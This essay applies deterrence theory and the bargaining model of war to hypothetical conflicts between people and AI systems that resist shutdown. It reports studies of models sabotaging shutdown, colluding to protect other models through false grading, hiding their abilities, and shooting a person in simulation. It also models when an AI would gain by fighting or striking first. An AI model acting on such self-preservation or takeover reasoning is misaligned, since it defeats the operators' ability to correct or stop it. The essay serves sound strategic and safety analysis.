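# Coercive power and deterrence when AI systems can physically resist human control

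## What coercion means when the other side is a machine

People usually control an AI system by being able to switch it off. An off switch is less effective once the system commands mobile machines that carry their own power. Suppose an AI system runs several hundred driverless trucks and cranes and a few dozen patrol drones at a large port. The operators tell it to stop, but it continues. The trucks run on batteries, copies of the software run in data centres abroad, and the drones keep technicians away from the control room. The operators can disable the machines by force, if they are strong enough, or threaten to destroy the system unless it stops.

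Nobody knows whether such a threat would work, because no AI system has yet put people in this position. Most of the relevant theory dates from the Cold War, when strategists studied how weapons too destructive to use could still influence a rival. They had human opponents in mind. Much of their reasoning also applies to machines, but their assumption that the other side has something to lose may not.

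### Brute force and coercion

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the American economist Thomas Schelling distinguished brute force from coercion. Brute force takes or destroys something directly, without needing the other side to comply, as when a landlord carries a tenant's furniture into the street. Coercion gets the other side to act as one wants by threatening harm it can avoid by complying. *The Art of Coercion* (2025), Pauly's study of threats against countries with nuclear weapons programmes, gives the example of library late fees, which press borrowers to return books without the library sending anyone to collect them.

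Schelling observes in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that brute force succeeds when it is used, while the power to hurt works best when held in reserve. Brute force is also more limited, because it can achieve only what needs no cooperation from the other side. An army could wreck every truck at the port, but that would not get the system to unload a ship or disclose where its other copies run. Those tasks need the machine's cooperation, and a threat is one way to get it.

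Deterrence is coercion that aims to stop a party from doing something it has not yet done. Schelling coined the word "compellence" in his chapter *The Art of Commitment* for coercion that aims to make a party do something, such as stop, disarm or submit. A driver who parks across a lane deters others from driving through, because the parked car doesn't move and anyone who kept driving would cause the collision. A landlord who turns off the water and electricity until the tenant moves out is using compellence.

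The order to stop at the port is closer to compellence than to deterrence, despite how it sounds, because the system is already doing what it is being told to stop. This puts the operators at a disadvantage. Someone who deters can make a threat and wait, but someone who compels has to act first, set a deadline and say how much compliance will be enough. "Halt every truck" has an obvious end point, while "return to human control" could mean almost anything. People who expect a system to resist therefore have some reason to make their threats before it starts.

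Soldiers tend to dislike this vocabulary. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, notes that the word "coercion" suggests blackmail to them. Coercion does resemble blackmail, and Schelling does not hide the resemblance.

### What a working threat needs

A threat needs four things: the ability to do the harm, the will to do it, a clear demand, and assurance, which is a believable promise not to do the harm if the other party complies.

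A side can easily have the ability to carry out a threat without the will, or the reverse. Schelling retells an episode from Joseph Conrad's *The Secret Agent* in which a bomb-maker walks freely past the London police because they believe he would blow himself up along with anyone who tried to arrest him. Without that belief, the explosive in his pocket would do little to protect him. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, expresses doubt about ability as "you can't shoot straight" and doubt about will as "you don't have the guts". The port's operators could face both. They may lack the ability, because destroying the trucks leaves the copies abroad untouched. The system may also doubt their will, because the harm would fall on their own port, and perhaps on data centres that hospitals and banks also use.

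A clear demand needs a recipient who can understand it and carry it out. Schelling points out that in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States knew what it wanted removed and knew that the Soviet Union could remove it. When American aircraft began bombing North Vietnam in 1965, the American government may not have known how far the North Vietnamese government controlled the guerrillas in the South, and the North Vietnamese government may not have known either. An AI system with many copies raises the same problem, because the copy that receives the threat may be unable to stop the others, and the people making the threat may be unable to tell whether it can.

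Assurance is the easiest of the four to forget. "One more step and I shoot" works only because it also implies that I won't shoot if you stop. Pauly describes an assurance dilemma, in which what a coercer does to make a threat more believable makes the promise of restraint less believable. Targets have reason to fear that they will suffer even if they comply, because the coercer may have further demands, other coercers may punish them on their own account, and conceding may reveal something that invites new threats.

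All of these look worse for an AI system than for a small state. A company that promises to leave the system running does not speak for the army, the courts or foreign governments. Standing down could expose the hidden copies. Developers also routinely retrain and replace models, so a system that complied could still expect to be gone within months. Pauly suggests that the coercer separate its demands, so that a partial concession avoids some of the punishment; show that it controls the other parties who might punish; and tell the target what it already knows, so that conceding reveals nothing new. Operators could do the last of these fairly easily, but they would find it much harder to control every government and company with an interest in the matter.

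Coercion is hardest when the demand is permanent shutdown and the penalty is destruction. Complying and refusing then lead to much the same outcome, so the threat gives the system no reason to yield. To make a threat work, operators would have to demand less, such as a halt, and promise to store the model's weights (the numbers that hold what it has learned). The bargaining model of war, which treats fighting as a failed deal, helps to answer whether such a promise could be relied on.

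### Whether a machine has anything to lose

Schelling wrote in 1966 that forcible action works against weeds and floods, but hurting requires a victim that can feel pain or has something to lose. One of his examples is a driver who tries to go first through an intersection, counting on the other driver to value his car and his limbs. The example ends with the sentence "The threat of pure damage will not work against an unmanned vehicle." Unmanned vehicles could not make decisions then, but an AI system driving one can. Whether the threat works on such a system depends on whether the prospect of loss changes what it does.

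Sekatskaya (2026) argues in *Against Coercion* that a strategy of "align or be destroyed" can succeed only if the AI system has a functional value of self-preservation and its designers permanently keep an advantage over it in both information and physical power. A system has this functional value if it acts in ways that require its own continuation, whatever it does or doesn't feel. Sekatskaya holds that present models already meet the self-preservation condition, but that people cannot keep their advantage forever over systems that surpass them in speed and intelligence. The threat also gives the system a motive to hide its disagreement. Hidden disagreement matters little if people only need a truck to stop, but faked compliance is nearly useless when they have to rely on what the system reports.

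Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, are more sceptical about threats. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, they argue that deterrence relies on an adversary that perceives threats, weighs consequences and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment. They think a powerful rogue AI, meaning an AI system acting outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend, would probably not fit that description. Part of this is hard to square with their description of the system as self-preserving, because a system that preserves itself has something to lose and ought to be easier to threaten. Their better argument is that a system that can copy itself and secure its own computing power and energy may be out of reach of sanctions, lawsuits and even bombs. Whether a system could do this is largely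 an engineering question, which people can at least try to answer.

The psychologist Peter J. Marshall doubts that survival means the same thing for a machine as for an animal. In an article that Digi24 published in Romanian as *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?*, Marshall compares a rabbit running from a fox with a model that edits a shutdown script. Both keep going, but the rabbit stays alive only as long as its body keeps rebuilding itself, for example by replacing its gut lining every few days. A threat could still coerce a machine, since it needs only to affect behaviour, but we cannot assume that a machine would dread destruction as an animal seems to.

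### Punishment and denial

One side can threaten to inflict pain on the other, which is punishment, or to make the other's plan fail, which is denial. Swan, in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, explains denial using the way people secure their cars. A steering lock deters thieves by making the car harder to steal, rather than by threatening a punishment such as prison.

Denial requires much less of its target than punishment does. A thief who does not mind prison will still pass over a car he cannot start. Similarly, an AI system that placed no value on its own survival might drop a plan it expected to fail, provided it had a goal and could forecast. Denial therefore seems safer to rely on when nobody knows what a machine has to lose. *Deterrence through Inflicting Costs* notes that the line between denial and punishment is blurred. A threat to destroy a machine is both,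 because a system that aims to finish a task cannot do so once it is destroyed. It could therefore have a reason to avoid destruction even without anything like fear.

Whether harm coerces also depends on whom it reaches. Schelling writes that the German bombs that fell on London in 1940 were pure violence to the people underneath, but a cause of inefficiency to Churchill's government. Soldiers who duck, run or surrender under fire are giving way to coercion, while their high command sees only a loss of strength. Robots remove the frightened soldier, so shooting at a driverless truck only wears down the fleet, unless the loss matters to whatever directs the fleet. The closest test of this so far is the use of robots in combat in Ukraine.

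### Refusing, preventing shutdown, fighting a state

Resistance comes in three very different degrees of severity. The mildest is refusing an order, which is sometimes what people should want. In September 2026 the RoboHarm benchmark gave hazardous instructions to three AI systems controlling real robot arms. ČT24's *„Probodni, co není chleba.“ AI vícekrát poslechla, robot „útočil“ na panenku* describes one instruction, which was to stab whatever on the table was not bread, when the other object was a lifelike doll. The worry was that the systems refused too rarely. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) counted 22 explicit safety refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model refusing one task.

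Preventing a shutdown goes further than refusing a task. *The shutdown problem*, a philosophical paper, mentions systems that disable their off switches or copy themselves to new servers. A test in which models could protect other models shows where refusal turns into prevention. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 openly declined tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro instead invented technical justifications for marking the other model's wrong answers as correct, to lift its score above the shutdown threshold. Open refusal leaves people informed and in charge, whereas false marks deceive them and take away their control over the shutdown.

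There is one demonstration with a physical machine. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, published in February 2026, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies the risk of losing control of AI, had a language model steer a robot dog on patrol in a room with a shutdown button. When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, for instance by changing the relevant code, which did not require the dog to physically guard the button. The model resisted shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation.

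Researchers disagree about what such results imply about self-preservation. According to BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, researchers at Google DeepMind attributed Palisade's earlier, purely virtual results to ambiguous instructions. If they are right, a clearer order would fix the problem and a threat would add little. But ambiguity cannot fully explain the resistance, because Schlatter and colleagues (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, found that some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of trials even when explicitly told not to.

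The remaining degree of resistance is fighting a state, which no AI system has come close to doing. It would need weapons, energy, repairs and supplies, and would have to maintain them while an army tried to cut them off. A model that edits a shutdown script has shown none of these abilities, and its operators can still turn it off. Threats become important only when operators can no longer do that.

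An AI system that can keep technicians out of a control room can also make threats of its own, such as to drop containers from cranes unless it is left running. Schelling observes that opposing strengths may cancel each other out but that the power to hurt does not, so each side could threaten to hurt the other. People may also be easier to threaten than a machine, because they plainly have something to lose. Current models would be capable of the violence itself. *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) gave models a simulated delivery robot with a gun. In 21 of 30 runs, GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking a warehouse entrance. Three other models never shot anyone. Shooting someone who is in the way is brute force rather than coercion, but a system could use the same gun to make a threat.

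Whether states can deter one another from racing to build advanced AI is a separate question, because the party under threat there is a government. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) discusses it.

No AI system has fought a state or backed down in a confrontation with one, so the evidence has to come from other sources. Formal models, such as *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), show when a system with goals unlike ours would gain by confronting people, given assumptions that may not hold. The war in Ukraine provides battlefield observations, mostly of robots operated by people. Counts of machines and engineering estimates help in estimating what each side could destroy. History includes many weaker parties who had to choose between yielding and being destroyed, though all of them were human. Political scientists have compiled statistics on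 how often threats between states succeed. Researchers have also run simulated crises in which officials or language models made the decisions, but nobody's survival was at stake.

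## The bargaining model of war applied to humans and AI

War destroys things that both sides want. If a port's operators fought an AI system for control of the port, the winner would be left with fewer trucks and cranes. Both sides could do better by agreeing in advance to the division they expected the fighting to produce, and keeping the machinery. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational leaders still go to war instead of finding such a deal. Goldstein (2025), a philosopher, asks the same about people and AI systems in *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, and thinks the usual obstacles to a deal would be especially large between them.

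### The deals that beat fighting

Fearon's simplest example has two people bargaining over $100. If they can't agree, each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

Goldstein uses a slightly different version, which also appears in Robert Powell's work on the same puzzle. Two sides, A and B, divide a pot worth 1. In a war, A wins the whole pot with chance p, B wins it with chance 1 − p, and the fighting destroys a share d of it. War is therefore worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. In a peaceful deal A needs at least p(1 − d). B needs at least (1 − p)(1 − d), so the most A can get is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). Between these two limits lies the bargaining range, the set of peaceful divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. Its width is exactly d, the share that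 a war would have destroyed. (Goldstein's text gives the top of the range as (1 − p)(1 − d), but that is B's minimum, which has to come off the whole to give A's maximum.)

Suppose people have probability p of winning a war against the AI, and war destroys a fraction d of the pot they are dividing. If p is 0.5 and d is 0.2, war is worth 0.4 to each side, so both do at least as well by agreeing to give people any share from 0.4 to 0.6. If p is 0.9, the range is 0.72 to 0.92. An uneven balance of power shifts the range but doesn't eliminate it. Keeping the peace may still require a large concession. If people held 0.9 of the pot and the AI had an even chance of winning, people would have to give up at least 0.3 of the pot to avoid war.

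Fearon's own version gives each side a separate cost of fighting, so it can address the worry that a machine may have nothing to lose. Suppose that in the $100 example fighting costs people $20 and costs the machine nothing. The machine will refuse anything below $50, while people will accept as little as $30. They can agree on any split that gives people between $30 and $50. A machine that doesn't mind losses can hold out for more, but people can still settle with it if it wants some of what is at stake.

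The model assumes that the disputed good can be divided and that neither side prefers an all-or-nothing gamble to a certain share. An AI system might violate the second assumption, for instance if its goal required nearly all the world's computing power and half would be useless to it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that a deal would exist even then, because the two sides could hold a lottery with the same odds as the war but none of the destruction. But the loser would have no reason to honour the result.

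According to Powell, this leaves two broad explanations of war between rational parties. They may lack the information to find a deal, or they may have a commitment problem, meaning they can't trust each other to keep one. Goldstein discusses information failures and two kinds of commitment problem, power shifts and missing focal points. Nobody has measured p or d for a conflict between people and AI, so the model can show which combinations of values lead to war but not how likely those combinations are.

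### Information failures

Each side decides whether to fight using its own estimate of the odds. Suppose people put their chance of winning at 0.9, the AI puts its chance at 0.4, and war would destroy 0.2 of what is at stake. People will demand at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the total, and the AI will demand at least 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. These demands add up to 1.04, which is more than there is to share, so no deal is acceptable to both.

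The two estimates add up to 1.3, so at least one of them is wrong. A deal can still be possible despite some overconfidence, and a more destructive war takes more overconfidence to start. When d is 0.2, the estimates can add up to as much as 1.25 before the bargaining range disappears. If the war would destroy 0.3 of the pot instead, the original two estimates would produce demands of 0.63 and 0.28, and a deal would be possible again.

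Goldstein gives many reasons why people would find it hard to estimate an AI's chances of winning a war. Scores on multiple-choice tests do not translate into those chances. There is no record of wars between people and AI, and the fighting might be over data and networks rather than land. Biological and chemical weapons may not harm a machine. AI systems also act unpredictably in unfamiliar situations, and researchers have little insight into how the systems make decisions.

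These reasons explain why both sides would be uncertain about who would win, but not why they would disagree. Two equally unsure sides could both put the odds at even and settle. Goldstein therefore adds that AI systems may analyse evidence differently from people, that many people will refuse to believe a machine could beat them, and that both sides have reasons to bluff. The first two points are hard to reconcile with Goldstein's assumption that both sides play their best strategy. Fearon, following the economist John Harsanyi, holds that fully rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate. If they don't, at least one of them is reasoning badly. That may well happen, but it would explain war by a failure of reasoning rather than by the strategies of rational sides.

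Even rational parties can disagree about who would win a war when they have reason to keep secrets. Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chance at about even. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. Telling the Russians wouldn't have solved the problem, because they had no reason to believe it, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. An AI system that had found a flaw in a navy's communications would face the same problem, since engineers would repair the flaw as soon as they learned of it.

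A capable system may also have reason to look weak. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models a situation in which people would halt a highly capable AI if they knew what it could do. If such systems are not too common and hiding is easy enough, every highly capable system hides its ability, including those whose goals match ours. Tests then fail to identify the capable systems, and catching a system hiding its ability does not show that it is hostile.

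Two sides can also agree completely about the odds and still fight, because one does not know how costly the other would find a war. In Fearon's version of the model, which gives each side its own cost of war, suppose both sides agree that people have an even chance of winning and that war would cost people 0.1. War would cost the AI either 0.05 or 0.3, and people think the two equally likely. If people demand 0.55 of the pot, the AI will accept in either case. If they demand 0.8, the AI will accept only if its cost is 0.3. Otherwise it will fight, and war is worth 0.4 to people. The larger demand gives people 0.6 on average, which is more than the safe 0.55, so people who reason correctly will make it and accept an even chance of war.

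Asking the AI how much it minds would not help. Its best answer is whichever one leads people to demand the least, true or not, so the answer carries no information. Fearon shows that this holds generally for statements that have no downside for the speaker. A signal is believable only if a less determined party would not want to send it, as with mobilising troops, and such signals can themselves cause a war.

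Information failures explain the start of a war better than how long it lasts. Powell cites Fearon's finding that after a few years of civil war, both sides usually understand each other's strength and determination quite well. If they keep fighting, something else must be stopping them from settling.

### Power shifts and preventive war

A deal that suits both sides now may no longer suit a side that becomes stronger. Goldstein thinks this is a particular danger with AI, because AI systems keep improving. Humans, as the declining side, could start a preventive war, which is a war that a side begins because it expects to be weaker later.

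Suppose there are two rounds, each with a pot worth 1. Whoever wins a war in the first round keeps both pots, but the fighting destroys 0.2 of each. People have a 0.8 chance of winning in the first round, but only 0.1 in the second. If they fight in the first round, they can expect 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.28.

If humans keep the peace, they can get at most the whole pot, which is 1, in the first round. In the second round, a war would be worth only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 to them, and they get no more than that from peace if the AI, now stronger, takes the whole surplus from avoiding war. Peace therefore brings them at most 1.08 in total, and they do better to attack. Even if the AI left them the whole surplus in the second round, they would get 0.28 in that round and 1.28 in total, which is no better than fighting.

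Yet both sides would prefer some deals to this war. If people got 0.7 of the pot in each round, they would have 1.4 in total and the AI would have 0.6, compared with the 0.32 it would get from fighting at once. But in the second round the AI would have no reason to keep handing over 0.7, since people would by then settle for 0.08. Both sides can see this in advance, so they fight even though they agree about the odds and neither has a secret.

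Fearon points out that the declining side need not expect an attack in order to fight. It fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, which in this example would give it a share of 0.08.

Whether war breaks out depends partly on how fast power shifts. If the human chance fell only to 0.5 in the second round, peace could bring people up to 1.4, and the AI could avert war by giving them enough of the first pot. Powell finds a general rule for a conflict with many rounds in which both sides care almost as much about the future as the present. War follows if the fall in one side's chance from one round to the next, multiplied by 1 − d, is larger than d. With d at 0.2, this means a fall of more than 0.25. An AI that gained a few percentage points between renegotiations could keep compensating people for their decline, but not after a sudden large gain.

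Goldstein gives three reasons to expect large or sudden shifts in power. AI systems improve predictably with more data and computing power, they sometimes acquire abilities abruptly, and they can increasingly help to improve AI itself. All three concern general ability, and Goldstein's point about tests applies here too, because nobody knows how much a better model would raise its side's chance of winning a war. People would presumably still have some AI systems that obeyed them, and those would improve as well.

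The historical precedents are less clear-cut than the model. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from becoming a nuclear power. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of the Russian army, and some scholars think this is why they went to war. Fearon is more cautious, because the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. On this reading, fear of decline made them more willing to risk war but did not cause it alone.

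People would also have to notice the shift in power early enough to act. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that experts disagree about whether we would detect a misaligned AI before it was in control. It also describes how people's fear that the AI will gain the upper hand and the AI's fear that people will shut it down could reinforce each other. Goldstein likewise observes that a side gaining power may strike first if it expects a preventive attack.

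The temptation to attack is greater if striking first improves the odds of winning. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose the odds are even unless one side attacks first, which gives it a 0.65 chance of winning. With d at 0.2, each side expects 0.52 from a surprise attack, and no division of the pot gives both that much. People might have this advantage if they could cut the power before a system copied itself elsewhere, and the system might have it if it could act before they noticed. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often caused wars by themselves. He thinks they mostly narrow the range of deals both sides would accept and make other problems harder to solve.

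Powell adds that war may also start because deterrence works but costs too much to maintain. In 1953 President Eisenhower was considering whether to attack the Soviet Union before it had a large nuclear force. He wrote to his secretary of state that the expense of staying ready indefinitely could drive the United States to war or to "some form of dictatorial government". The expense of guarding indefinitely against an AI, at every data centre where it might run, could likewise tempt humans to attack it.

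People can also act preventively by stopping AI development instead of going to war. In another of Mohseni's models, people can halt the move to a more capable and independent AI after the first of two periods, and they do so if they expect to be worse off in the second. Halting can rule out a future that both sides would have preferred. A believable promise from the AI would prevent this loss, but the promise would have to bind a system that might later outwit its enforcers. Mohseni concludes that such commitments are most likely to work if people secure them while they still have leverage.

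### Why an off switch is a bargain over power

Goldstein points out that an AI that accepts an off switch as part of a bargain also becomes weaker in every later dispute. Suppose a system without an off switch has a 0.6 chance of winning a war, so that war is worth 0.48 to it when d is 0.2. People offer it half the pot if it accepts a switch, which looks acceptable because it is more than war is worth. Once the switch is in place, the system's chance of winning falls to 0.05 and war is worth only 0.04. People could then cut its share from 0.5 to 0.04, and it would have no better option. A system that can work this out will refuse the original offer, even if the people making it are sincere.

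The promise to store a system's weights if it halts has the same weakness, because the halted system can do nothing if people delete the weights. Goldstein sees the reverse problem when an AI asks for the right to improve itself, because granting it would leave people weaker.

States have faced this problem over territory. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they feared he would use the islands to press for more, and a destructive war followed. Carthage is the starkest example of what the weaker side has to fear. It gave up its weapons, and Rome then made a harsher demand.

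Goldstein thinks compromise is especially difficult here, because even a limited right to self-improvement shifts power somewhat. But Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which the sides bargain over land that also affects their strength, and they never fight if each small concession changes the odds of winning only slightly. In Powell's version, a concession is sure to cause war only if it shifts the odds by at least d/(1 − d), or 0.25 when d is 0.2. This suggests that a switch covering one data centre at a time would be easier to agree on than a single switch for everything. The resulting peace might still be bad for the AI, which could give up most of its power in small steps, none of them worth fighting over.

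### Missing focal points

Many wars stay limited because both sides stop at the same lines. Goldstein explains this with Schelling's idea of a focal point, an option that stands out to both parties, so that each expects the other to choose it. For example, people asked to name the same positive number without consulting one another tend to choose 1. In war, coastlines, national borders and the distinction between nuclear and other weapons have served as focal points.

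Goldstein represents the choice between total and limited war as a stag hunt, a game in which both players do best if both cooperate, but each should cooperate only if it expects the other to. Humans choose the row, the AI chooses the column, and the human payoff is listed first.

| | AI: total war | AI: limited war |
|---|---|---|
| **People: total war** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| **People: limited war** | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

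Both sides prefer a limited war. But if people expect total war from the AI, they get 0.1 by fighting a total war and nothing by holding back. So either kind of war is stable once both sides expect it. With these payoffs, people should hold back only if they think the AI is more than 50% likely to do the same.

Limits that both sides recognise would help create that confidence, but Goldstein thinks many would be missing. States spare each other's civilians partly because each has civilians of its own. An AI may have no civilians, cities or territory, so people would have nothing equivalent to spare in return. Its data centres may be inside human cities, where attacking them would also kill people. Even tit for tat, the strategy of treating others as they treated you, requires some way to match one side's action with a comparable response.

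This is probably the weakest of Goldstein's three causes of war. Fearon thinks that two parties in a stag hunt could easily solve their problem by talking, and Powell regards such games as at best a weak explanation of why wars happen. Goldstein's claim is somewhat different, since it is mostly about how a war would escalate after it had started, when talking is harder. Goldstein also conflates recognising limits on war with having a reason to respect them. A language model trained on human writing has read about the Geneva Conventions and could recognise the same limits as people do, but it may have no reason to respect them, because it has no hospitals or prisoners of its own to protect.

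### Goldstein's remedies

To reduce information failures, Goldstein recommends tests of the abilities that matter in war, research into how AI systems work internally, war games, and AI systems that weigh evidence as people do. Better measurement would not remove every danger, because preventive war can happen even when both sides know the odds exactly, and an accurate test could convince people to attack. Mohseni warns against halting AI on the basis of capability alone, because such a rule gives every capable system a reason to hide its abilities.

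Goldstein would slow shifts in power by limiting how fast AI systems improve and stopping them from improving other AI systems. This follows directly from the model, in which slower shifts are easier to bargain over. But people would have to restrain themselves and one another before there is any AI to bargain with.

The remedies for missing focal points are stranger. Goldstein suggests separating civilian from military AI, giving AI systems bodies, and even giving them a territory such as Antarctica, so that a war could be about its borders. A territory would give an AI something to lose, but also a base, which would shift power towards it. An easier option, which goes back to the physicist Leo Szilard, is to publish a price list matching, for example, each human city with a particular cluster of computers.

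Goldstein also proposes making peace more valuable, through trade and through democratic institutions that include AI systems. Salib and Goldstein (2026) develop the trade proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, arguing that people could not credibly promise to leave AI systems running as those systems grew more capable. A contract not to destroy each other would not solve this problem, because the victim of a breach might not survive to sue. They propose many small contracts instead. Each would be enforceable, and the prospect of more would give both sides a reason to keep the peace. Mohseni replies that this works only while the AI gains enough from trading with people.

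Even a lasting peace might leave people badly off. In the two-round example, peace in the second round could leave them with 0.08 of the pot. Mohseni compares peaceful deals with life before AI, and finds that an AI that does not care about people will leave them as well off as before only if they have enough leverage. Leverage can come from the AI's dependence on what people supply, or from the damage they could do to it, measured against what it can produce. Suppose people need 0.3 of all resources to be as well off as before, and the AI would lose only 0.1 of its output without them. They would then need to be able to destroy more than another 0.2 of what it could produce. As the AI grows more productive, the same bombs can destroy a smaller share of its output. Once it no longer needs people, their ability to damage it is their only leverage, and Mohseni recommends preserving it.

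### Human-level power and the assumption of two sides

Goldstein limits the argument to AI systems with roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems would pose little danger, and much stronger ones would have no more need to bargain with us than we have with ants. For example, if people had a 1% chance of winning and the war would destroy 1% of the pot, there would still be a bargaining range, but it would leave people with between 1% and 2% of the pot.

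One commenter on the online introduction to *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* doubted Goldstein's view that human level is a wide middle range of capability. If AI systems pass through it quickly, the bargaining model will apply only briefly. Another commenter expected an AI disaster to resemble a hurricane or an asteroid, which nobody can negotiate with. The comparison seems too strong for a system that has goals and can predict what people will do, but it may fit one far more powerful than we are.

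Another objection in the same thread was that AI systems probably won't form a united side, and neither will humans. Goldstein replied that the paper discusses the issue without resolving it. The argument requires one AI, or several acting together, with enough power to compete with states. Goldstein imagines AI systems pooling money in cryptocurrency, voting online and punishing defectors with cyberattacks. They might also fight a civil war inside a weak state without forming a government.

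Divisions on the human side could make war more likely. Powell shows that a state may fight even when peace would be better for the country as a whole, if winning would help the ruling faction stay in power. Goldstein similarly worries that leaders might start a conflict with AI systems to distract voters who had lost their jobs to AI.

Divisions on the AI side would make a deal harder to keep. Mohseni considers a population of AI variants that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Suppose some variants leave people 0.3 of the resources and others leave them nothing. If monitors catch half of the selfish variants and confiscate half of what those have, the expected penalty is 0.25. That is less than the 0.3 they gain by not sharing, so the selfish variants spread. By the same reasoning, copies that broke an agreement would outgrow copies that kept it unless the penalty was large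 enough. This counts against another of Goldstein's suggestions, building AI systems so differently that they struggle to coordinate, because systems that were less able to wage war together would also be less able to make peace.

Many separate AI systems would not necessarily balance one another either. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that several equally capable systems might join forces rather than let people play them off against each other. The systems might also fail to bargain among themselves. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* warns that such a failure could, at worst, cause human extinction. People could die in a war between AI systems without having had any part in the negotiations.

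## When a machine would gain by yielding

The bargaining model is about finding a division that both sides would prefer to war. When people order the system at the port to halt, it faces a narrower choice. It can comply and risk being switched off for good later, or fight to make sure that never happens. Its choice depends partly on how much it would lose by complying, and people control much of that.

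Denis Saklakov's *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* models this choice. The agent earns a reward r for each time step it keeps working. It discounts future rewards, valuing a reward one step away at g times the same reward now. If it complies, people have a chance s at each step of shutting it down permanently, after which it earns nothing. Complying is therefore worth r + g(1 − s)r + g²(1 − s)²r + …, which equals r/(1 − g(1 − s)).

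If the agent fights, it loses C once and earns nothing during that step, but then collects r at every later step with no risk of shutdown. Fighting is worth gr/(1 − g) − C. With g at 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per step (s = 0.01), complying is worth about 50r and fighting about 99r − C, so the agent fights if C is below about 49r, or 49 steps' worth of reward.

A less patient agent would give up much less to fight. Fighting loses it the present step's reward. With g at 0.9 and s at 0.1, it fights only if the further loss is below about 3.7r. With both at 0.5, it would not fight even if there were no further loss, because it cares little about later rewards.

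Saklakov concludes that a misaligned agent, meaning one whose goals include no aversion to harming or disempowering people, will almost inevitably have an incentive to fight. But fighting is the better choice in only two of the paper's six worked examples. The conclusion rests on a theorem by Turner and colleagues (2021) that the best plan for nearly all possible goals avoids shutdown. An agent can prefer to stay on, though, and still expect to lose more than it gains by fighting. An aligned agent never fights in this model, but only because Saklakov represents alignment as an enormous penalty for fighting.

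### Trusting the machine or striking first

People will also act on what they expect the machine to do. Saklakov describes a game in which people either trust the agent or try to shut it down first, while the agent either cooperates or fights. Most of the payoffs are in words rather than numbers, with people's listed first:

| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
|---|---|---|
| **People trust it** | High, high | Very low, value of a successful fight |
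| **People strike first** | Moderate, zero | Low, low |

According to Saklakov's equilibrium theorem, peace depends on whether the agent would gain by fighting people who trusted it. If it would gain, or neither gain nor lose, there is no stable peace, because people foresee the betrayal and strike first, which leaves the agent no reason to hold back. If it would lose by fighting, trust and cooperation can be an equilibrium, meaning neither side would want to change its choice on its own.

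But peace is not guaranteed even then. An agent that expects people to strike first gains nothing by cooperating, so it may as well fight, and people who expect a fight would rather strike first. Saklakov accepts that suspicion alone could make people attack an agent that had no wish to fight them. They could not easily settle the question by inspecting the agent, because they would have to work out its best plan both with and without a fight. Computer scientists know of no efficient general method for doing this when the agent has incomplete information.

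Saklakov's theorem also keeps s fixed while people decide whether to trust the agent, which is odd because trusting it would presumably mean shutting it down less often. If they never shut it down, s would be zero. Complying would then be worth 100r and fighting 99r − C, so even an agent with no regard for people would do better to comply. But if C is zero and fighting is sure to succeed, a 1 in 5,000 chance of shutdown per step is enough to make fighting the better choice. Peace therefore depends on what people can promise as well as on what the agent wants, and people have good reasons not to promise a misaligned system that they will never shut it down.

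### When the machine might lose

Saklakov assumes that a machine that fights always wins, which leaves out most of what an army is for. In a simple extension that is not in the paper, the machine wins with probability q, and people destroy it if it loses. With g at 0.99, fighting is then worth 99qr − C.

If fighting itself does the machine no harm and s is 0.01, the machine needs a chance of winning above about 0.51 to gain by fighting. If s rises to 0.05, complying is worth only about 17r, and a chance of 0.17 is enough.

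| Chance of shutdown per step after complying | Value of complying | Chance of winning needed if C = 0 | Chance of winning needed if C = 20r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 91r | 0.92 | Never worth fighting |
| 0.01 | 50r | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| 0.05 | 17r | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| 0.2 | 5r | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Threatening a machine that complies therefore makes fighting more attractive to it. Suppose the army keeps the port system's chance of winning at 0.3, and fighting itself uses up nothing the system values. The army then deters the system when s is 0.01 but not when s is 0.05. Officials who responded to the system's compliance by discussing when to delete it could undo this deterrence. Lowering s from 0.05 to 0.01 would let people deter a machine three times as likely to win. Assurance matters as much as force here and may cost less.

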